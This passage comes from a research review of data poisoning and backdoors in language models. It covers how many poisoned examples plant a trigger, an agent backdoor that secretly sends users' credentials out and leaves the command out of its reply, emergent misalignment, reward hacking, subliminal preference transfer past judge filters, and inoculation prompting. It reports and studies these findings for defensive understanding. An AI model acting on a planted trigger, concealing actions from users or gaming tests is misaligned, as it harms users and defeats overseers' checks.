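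Training on the same 100 mislabelled examples gave an attack success rate of 21.4% after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the ten-epoch rate to 29.9%. The effect of a given number of poisoned examples therefore depends heavily on how many times the model sees each one and how far each update moves the weights.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make models fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They always used 756 poisoned examples, but varied how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. When the examples were all in two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When they were spread over 36 tasks, the trigger lowered scores by at least 42.9 points in every run. With only two tasks, a model can learn that the trigger matters in those tasks, whereas the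 trigger is the only thing that poisoned examples from many different tasks have in common.

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, planted behaviours that had no trigger. They altered between 1% and 10% of the responses in a 52,000-pair dataset, or 520 to 5,200 pairs. In one attack the altered responses mentioned a fast-food chain, and in the other they refused harmless requests with plausible reasons. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's older open OPT models and tested them on the 15,000 prompts of Dolly. The models mentioned the chain more often as the share of poisoned responses rose, and the largest model mentioned it most. Models trained on the refusals also gave new reasons for refusing questions that were not in the training data.

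These behaviours have no trigger, so they are not backdoors, and the clean examples directly oppose them. Shu and colleagues found no loss of academic knowledge in the poisoned models, but the model they tested scored only 25.4% before poisoning, on a test where guessing earns 25%, so the test could hardly have shown a loss.

A trigger can also be a topic, with no particular word or phrase required. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 training pairs with questions about Joe Biden and subtly negative answers. They compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter model with versions trained on other replacement pairs.

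| The 520 replacement pairs | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|
| None (original Alpaca data) | 0.0% |
| Questions about Biden with ordinary answers | 0.5% |
| Random questions, answered under the same instruction to be negative about Biden | 10.5% |
| Questions about Biden with negative answers | 44.5% |

The effect appeared only when the same examples contained both the topic and the slant, which is good evidence that the model learned to associate them. The attack had little effect on answers about comparable topics.

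The 44.5% success rate is about as high as this measure can go. When the researchers told the OpenAI model that wrote the slanted answers to be negative about Biden, only 44.0% of its answers were negative, because many of the questions asked for plain facts or achievements. The success rate was 26% with 26 poisoned examples and already 40% with 52.

The same ceiling affects comparisons between topics. With 520 examples, negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. The directly instructed model reached only 76.5% and 34.0% on these topics, so both attacks achieved about 94% of that model's rate. Yan and colleagues instead suggest that abortion was harder because the pretraining text contains much more discussion of it.

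Yan and colleagues found it harder to make the model insert a fixed, harmless line into every Python program it wrote. This began to work at about 260 poisoned examples. With 520, the model inserted the line on 39.6% of programming problems, compared with 95.7% when it was directly told to. The model had a less regular pattern to learn because the line was unrelated to the request and could go anywhere in the program.

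### Holding the count fixed while clean data grows

None of these studies varied the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poisoned data, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the dataset rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The main fine-tuning experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make it comply when a short trigger phrase followed the request. Each dataset combined ordinary instruction-response pairs, poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer, and an equal number of examples that paired a harmful request without the trigger with a refusal. The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained for one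 epoch in batches of 32. They ran each combination five times and took the median.

The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and they usually refused when a similar phrase replaced it. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests. It refused 93% of requests with the similar phrase and all requests with neither phrase.

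Souly and colleagues also tested whether the poison damaged general ability. On an easy 100-question science test, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison 50%. A developer choosing between the two fine-tuned models based on this test would have picked the poisoned one. The fine-tuned models lost some of their points because they often failed to give the letter of their answer.

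The researchers repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and added a second behaviour, answering English questions in German. For the German task they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

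The range of 50 to 90 applies only to the switch to German. Compliance with harmful requests again depended little on the amount of clean data, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did to learn it. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models, so the researchers could not determine why.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar pattern with a simpler behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model respond to a harmful request with a word of agreement. When the trigger was present, the rate of agreement rose steeply between 20 and 50 poisoned examples and approached 100%. The threshold stayed near 50 for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

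In their best-known experiment, Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

### The same hundred examples in 30 updates or 98

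The order of the examples determines how many updates contain poison. The table shows the effect of placing 100 poisoned examples at random in datasets of different sizes and training for one epoch in batches of 32, as in the Llama experiment.

| Dataset | Poison share | Updates in one epoch | Average poisoned examples per update | Updates with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 31 | 3.2 | 30 |
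| 10,000 | 1% | 313 | 0.32 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 3,125 | 0.032 | 98 |

In the smallest dataset, the 100 poisoned examples are spread over 30 of the 31 updates, with a little over three in each. In the largest, they are spread over 98 updates, so nearly every one is the only poisoned example in its update and supplies 1/32 of the average gradient. Their total contribution to the gradient updates is about the same in both cases because the number of poisoned examples is the same.

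Poisoned examples may even be more effective when they are spread across more batches. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch to German after a trigger. They varied how often poisoned batches appeared and what share of each was poisoned, from 10% to 50%. The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

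A plausible reason is that the gradients for all the examples in a batch are computed from the same weights, so one example's update cannot build on another's. Many optimisers also scale each step according to the size of recent gradients, so ten poisoned examples in a batch may move the weights much less than ten times as far as one. The two-number model includes neither effect, so it would not predict this result.

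Under this hypothesis, a larger clean dataset spreads the same poisoned examples over more training steps, but it also puts more clean updates between them, which can weaken the association. In the Llama experiment, these two effects must have been small or roughly balanced. Only the dataset of 1,000 has a density of poisoned examples comparable to those in the Pythia experiment, and Souly and colleagues expect real attacks to be much sparser. The German task on GPT-3.5 Turbo does not test the hypothesis because it used a batch size of 1, so the number of poisoned examples equalled the number of poisoned steps regardless of dataset size.

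Souly and colleagues also searched for equations that fitted their results. For Llama they obtained

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the poison count. By this equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is very slow growth but not zero. The equations are better guides to this trend than to actual counts. The one for the German task gives 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments required. The researchers themselves warn that many other equations would fit about as well.

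Other training settings had much larger effects than the amount of clean data did. For the German task with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In the Llama training, 20 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor at the beginning but failed when they all came at the end, where 100 worked well. The attack at the end needed more poison when more clean training came before it. Souly and colleagues could not explain this but suspect that clean training moves the weights to a place from which the behaviour is harder to learn. Poison at the end did little if the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last updates were so small.

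The amount of clean data has the least effect on a backdoor attack when the poisoned examples are scattered at random, as they would be if an attacker slipped them into a dataset that the developer later shuffled. Poisoned examples concentrated at the start of training were mostly ineffective, because later training on clean examples can remove a backdoor.

### A threshold in the hundreds

In these experiments the model had to switch language, comply with a request or write nonsense. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a more complicated behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. When the date in the system message (the developer's standing instructions at the top of the prompt) fell in a chosen year, the agent was meant to carry out the user's request, issue an extra command that sent the user's credentials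 to an outsider, and mention only the legitimate work in its reply.

To measure how many poisoned examples this took, the researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times with LoRA, for two epochs each time. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued the extra command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

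No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even where poison made up nearly half of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, the result depended heavily on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. In one case, four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other. A developer could not have told from the loss which runs had acquired the backdoor.

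Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the dataset does not. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, which supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker. They point out that runs with a poison share of 35% to 45% succeeded less often (6 of 17) than runs with a share of 25% to 35% (22 of 48). But across the whole range, success rose from none of the 18 runs with a share below 15% to all four runs above 65%. Runs with a high share also tended to have more poisoned examples, so this sweep cannot fully separate the two effects. They also varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, whereas Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold. Because every run lasted two epochs, runs with more clean data also made more updates.

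The share did affect whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. The table covers the 63 runs in which the backdoor installed.

| Clean examples | Runs with the behaviour installed | Of these, runs where it appeared on at most 2% of ordinary prompts | Median rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
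| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 issued the extra command on 2% or less of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. A model that issues the extra command on 94% of ordinary prompts has learned the behaviour but not to limit it to prompts with the trigger, and any routine check of its commands would reveal the problem.

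The two-number model offers a possible explanation. With 1,500 poisoned examples and 795 clean ones, almost all the early updates increase b, because a clean example lowers it only once the model has begun to misbehave on ordinary prompts. The model therefore first learns to issue the command everywhere, and two epochs may be too short for it to then learn when not to. Clean data has little effect on whether the model learns the behaviour but a large effect on which prompts produce it, so the attacker needs clean data to keep the backdoor hidden.

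### Why the thresholds differ

The counts in these studies range from a few dozen to about a thousand.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Training examples | Epochs | Poison count and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Positive label for a negative text | About 5,000 | 10 | 100 gave 92.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative answers on a topic | 52,000 | 3 | 52 gave 40%, near the ceiling |
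| Yan and colleagues | Extra line in a program | 52,000 | 3 | 520 gave 39.6% |
| Souly and colleagues | German answers | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 50 to 90 gave over 80% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Extra command, left out of the reply | 820 to 6,362 | 2 | Fewer than 750 never gave 90% |

Some of the variation comes from how the researchers counted examples. Training on 100 examples ten times makes as many contributions to the gradient as training on 1,000 examples once, though the repeated examples are less varied. The studies also set different standards for success. The attack on Biden would have failed the 90% standard used by Pallakonda and colleagues with any number of poisoned examples, because even a model given direct instructions was negative less than half the time.

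The behaviour itself probably accounts for more. A switch to German mostly requires a different first word, because the model then continues in that language. A refusal or a word of agreement also depends on how the response opens. The agent in *SilentCall*, by contrast, had to finish the correct command, add a long and exact second one, and then write a reply that didn't mention the second command. When the base model was shown such a command in its own history, it mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies, so the training also had to overcome this habit.

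Triggers also differ in how easily a model can tell them from ordinary text. A rare phrase does not appear in the clean data. The trigger in *SilentCall* was a year in a date, and every clean example contained a date from an earlier year. The model had to associate the behaviour with a small difference between otherwise identical prompts, so the clean examples would have interfered with this association more than in the other studies. No experiment has varied the trigger and the behaviour separately over this range, so how much each contributes is unknown.

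The effect of model size is inconsistent. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the planted errors as their 770-million-parameter one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a backdoor in a classification task needed 23 poisoned examples to work reliably in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. But Yan and colleagues' attack, which planted an extra line of code, worked less well in a 13-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one. When Li and colleagues tested a range of published attacks under the same conditions, success depended heavily on the model but did not rise or fall steadily with size. One attack, which plants a backdoor in one language and triggers it in another, failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters,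 although earlier work had reported almost perfect success in larger models.

"Near-constant" therefore applies within one row of the table. If the model, behaviour, trigger and training settings stay the same, adding clean data hardly changes the number of poisoned examples needed. This does not mean that 50, 250 or any other number is enough in general, or that a smaller number is safe. Sixty suspicious examples in a dataset of 100,000 could be enough to make a model switch languages but far too few to make an agent steal credentials.

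The same caution applies to the 250 documents in pretraining, which Souly and colleagues tested only with gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to plant an agent's behaviour during pretraining, which was followed by SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all the training, though both shares are larger than the 0.00016% that was enough for gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model. At 0.1%, the success rate over 32 attempts per prompt was 0.2% after pretraining and 22.5% after SFT. A test of the base model alone would have missed most of the effect, perhaps because the model had not yet learned to act as an agent.

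## How narrow training examples change behaviour elsewhere

In most of the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples showed the behaviour the attacker wanted, such as an answer in German or an extra command. A dataset can also give a model a general trait, such as a preference, a persona or a tendency to deceive, even if none of its examples states that trait. The trait can affect answers on subjects the dataset never mentions.

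### Insecure code

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 pairs in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaw, and the responses did not mention it. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

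The usual test has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Researchers collect many answers to each, and a judge model labels which are misaligned (roughly, malicious or harmful). After the training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models misaligned on the eight questions. The second dataset contains the same responses as the original one, so the effect depends on whether the user wanted insecure code as well as on the code itself.

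The effect can also be a backdoor, appearing only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model entirely on code, using 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the trigger was present and normal answers when it was absent.

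### Bad advice, odd tastes and old bird names

Training examples that contain no code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the bad examples must do more than undo that training.

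Taylor and colleagues (2025) used a milder kind of misbehaviour in their School of Reward Hacks dataset. In its examples, the assistant exploits the stated scoring method on low-stakes tasks instead of doing them well. For instance, if a prompt says that an essay will be scored on how many keywords it contains, the response might just repeat keywords. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Homeopathic Learning* that such examples contain no visible broad misalignment. Training on them still produced broad misalignment, while training on a control set of similar but honest responses did not.

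Even training on harmless answers can have this effect. Tan and colleagues wrote a dataset in which the assistant states unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. Models trained on it gave some misaligned answers to the eight questions, but models trained on popular tastes did not.

Another 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, produced a trait unrelated to harm. Each training prompt asked for the name of a bird, and each response was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". According to Clarke and colleagues, GPT-4.1 trained on these pairs adopted a broad 19th-century persona, though the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. None of the examples mentions a date, but most people who used these names lived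 in that period, and the model extended the association to other subjects.

The same study combined this kind of inference with a trigger. Its dataset included 90 personal questions with answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of these questions asked for a distinctive answer format. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary. After training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a prompt requested that format, it often identified itself as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who read the examples one at a time would have little reason to object, because a preference for Wagner does not by itself identify anyone.

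Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) studied models with as few as 500 million parameters and LoRA updates as small as rank 1 in a single matrix. Some of their 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. These models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

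The disagreement may come partly from the datasets, since bad advice tends to cause more misalignment than insecure code. The scoring may also contribute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment for the same answers changes substantially with a different judge model or threshold.

### Persona features and quick repairs

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the original model's internal state to see its effect.

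The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

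*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models, with misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active, but most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 more updates on secure code, with four examples in each. That makes 140 examples, though they report 120. The misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead, for the same number of updates, lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment.

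*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad datasets had responses of different lengths. How quickly good examples remove misalignment may therefore depend partly on superficial features of the data.

### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to supply flawed code without a warning, so making that character more prominent lowers the training loss on such examples. This also changes the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as Nazis or ways to make money, because the character has views on those too. The persona selection model follows the same reasoning.

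The model could also fit the examples by learning a narrow rule, which is to write flawed code when asked for Python and behave normally otherwise. This rule and a generally malicious persona predict the same responses to the training prompts, so by Bayes' rule the examples don't change the relative odds set by pretraining. Suppose malicious characters start with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and characters who are kind in everything except code start with 1 in 100,000. Six thousand examples could make both far more likely than an honest assistant, but the malicious characters would still be 100 times as likely as the others. In this account, the model adopts the general persona because pretraining has already made it the simpler choice.

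Fine-tuning seems to favour broad changes in behaviour over narrow ones, although it does not follow Bayes' rule. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a persona-related part of the model's internal state before any harmful training, and its experiments altering that part suggest that the persona is a cause of the misalignment.

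Most of the controls fit this explanation. An ordinary helpful assistant would write secure code, or flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, so neither control dataset is evidence of a malicious character. The bird names are more likely to come from a 19th-century writer than a modern one.

The unpopular tastes are harder to explain, because liking bad recorder music doesn't suggest malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless associates the answers with malicious intent, because a training prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the misalignment. Another possibility is that odd tastes make contrarian or provocative characters more likely, and these characters also say shocking things. The sarcasm features that Wang and colleagues found would fit this explanation.

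However, a complete change of persona cannot explain the measured rates. The model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on coding ones, whereas a model that had fully adopted a malicious persona would give them nearly all the time, whatever the format of the question.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied this dependence on context by measuring how far the original model's internal state for each of 822 test prompts lay from its average state for the training prompts. After the harmful training, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers rewrote the same training data from advice into code or the reverse, the code versions produced about half as much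 misalignment on average.

They also tested whether different datasets activate the same persona. Earlier work had found a direction in the model's internal state that seemed to represent misalignment in general. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. The two datasets had therefore changed the model in different ways.

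Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They note that models simply instructed to be evil showed almost no average correlation between distance and harmfulness (−0.08). But the correlations for the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the instructed and fine-tuned versions of one model, Olmo 3.1, had almost the same correlation. The results count against a single persona that takes over everywhere, but they are compatible with personas that become more likely in contexts similar to the training data, just as the weight of a style in the mixture account depends on the prompt.

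### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training examples seem unrelated to the trait they produce, whereas a bird name or a flawed program has a recognisable connection to its trait. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only responses that consisted of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student model on them without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning.

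This worked when the teacher and student started from the same initial model. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start with the same weights, and that a small change d to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. For any prompt, the outputs of the two models then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step changes the student's weights by

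step = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · step = η |Jd|²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompt is about, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves their distance along d unchanged. A lesson about numbers can therefore also shift the student's taste in animals. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different as well, and the overlap can be negative. The calculation applies only loosely to a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, because its weights have not changed. But it agrees with the result that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) cite in *Phantom Transfer*: the effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o.

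The effect can also disappear when the training setup changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 10,000 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the rate was 50.4% with rank-32 LoRA but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

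The effect also depended on the system message. The training prompts introduced the student as Qwen. When the test prompts introduced it as ChatGPT instead, the rate for the rank-32 model fell from 50.4% to 19.9%. Turning off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect, so the name had become something like an accidental trigger.

The claim in the title may not hold for every model. Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains these models.

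### Phantom Transfer

Random numbers are unusual training data, and a developer can avoid the problem by choosing a teacher from a different model family. Draganov and colleagues tested whether a hidden preference could spread through ordinary instruction data to unrelated models.

The teacher models, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, answered the Alpaca prompts under an instruction to be brief and to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers then removed every response in which a word list or a judge model detected a reference to the target. The remaining responses looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, such as one that explains an API as "A software intermediary."

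The students answered 50 differently worded questions about their favourites. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the preference almost never named the target. The table shows how often students named the target after training on each of three treated versions of Gemma's biased data.

| Student | Target | Random 10% removed | Filtered by an informed judge | Every response paraphrased |
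|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The researchers told one model, the informed judge, exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the examples, and removing them made little difference. Paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases, although Draganov and colleagues describe its reductions as marginal too. It did not stop the attack reliably, and in one case the rate went up.

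The preference also spread to models that did not share the teacher's initial weights. Qwen3-14B, trained on Gemma's data, named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. The calculation for subliminal learning cannot explain this. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from pretraining, so small choices of wording are linked to the same target in all of them.

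Some examples that the informed judge removed support this idea. One list of things people forget for a party included "Bin liners", a British term that the paraphrasing model changed to "Trash bags". Subtler clues like this may have remained in the examples that passed. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such choices, also transferred the preference better. Training on 5,000 of them made Gemma 3 name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 moderately open-ended prompts. However, when the researchers produced the bias by altering the teacher's internal state, the teacher's responses expressed the preference openly but mostly transferred it less well, which does not fit this idea.

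The main experiments used datasets written entirely by a biased teacher, which limits what they show about small amounts of poison. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. It worked as well with 2,000 biased examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. The two-number model predicts this for a behaviour without a trigger, because every clean example counteracts the behaviour. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the model more likely to favour Catholicism. Half of the 50,000 examples in that version were poisoned.

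### Inoculation prompting

If a model learns a broad trait because that trait best explains the training examples, a developer could supply a different explanation. Inoculation prompting does this by instructing the model, in the training prompts, to produce the unwanted behaviour. The training responses stay the same, and the developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The models normally picked up both habits. When every training prompt also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

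The SFT loss suggests how this works, because its push on a token is proportional to one minus the token's probability. If a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, so its general habits change less.

Similarly, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets (insecure code, School of Reward Hacks and unpopular tastes), while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. Inoculation also worked against the triggered version of the insecure-code dataset, and the developer did not need to know the trigger. An instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token was enough. Instructions that did not mention a trigger had much less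 effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other problems. In one, every training example was a program that cheated to pass the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, probably because it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions without learning to cheat. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. With a dataset that taught a model to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

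Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In four of their five tests, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained base model cheat, but inoculation still helped. The smaller push at the start of training therefore cannot fully explain the benefit, although the model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training.

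Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when they used it in reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude.

### Conditional misalignment

An instruction that appears in every training example can become a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. In the two-number model, the behaviour then comes from w, the effect of the instruction, rather than b, the language model's general tendency. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, where a language model behaves well on standard tests but becomes misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data.

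In one experiment, researchers applied inoculation to the Hitler dataset, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the special format. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers put the instruction back at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also took on the persona when told to be funny while roleplaying, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The opposite instruction could trigger the persona because it shared words with the original.

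In another experiment, on insecure code, even prompts that did not resemble the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back. Models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when a system message described them as truth-seeking or honest. The same messages did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they told an inoculated model that it wrote secure code.

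The educational control from the original study had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but gave them 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. For GPT-4.1, the legitimate reason in the training prompts limited where the misalignment appeared but did not remove it completely.

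The rate of misaligned answers depends on which model wrote the training responses and whether they include reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to trivia questions and tested them with the same inoculation prompt used in training. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's responses, but 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the basic version of the experiment and 3.1% when the training responses included written reasoning. This reasoning states that the user wants a wrong answer, which probably serves as a further explanation for giving one.

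Some combinations show hardly any conditional misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found three misaligned answers out of 721 when the prompts were harmless. But *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that a related method, which uses an invented word in the inoculation prompt, produced models that often misbehaved even when the prompt negated the instruction.

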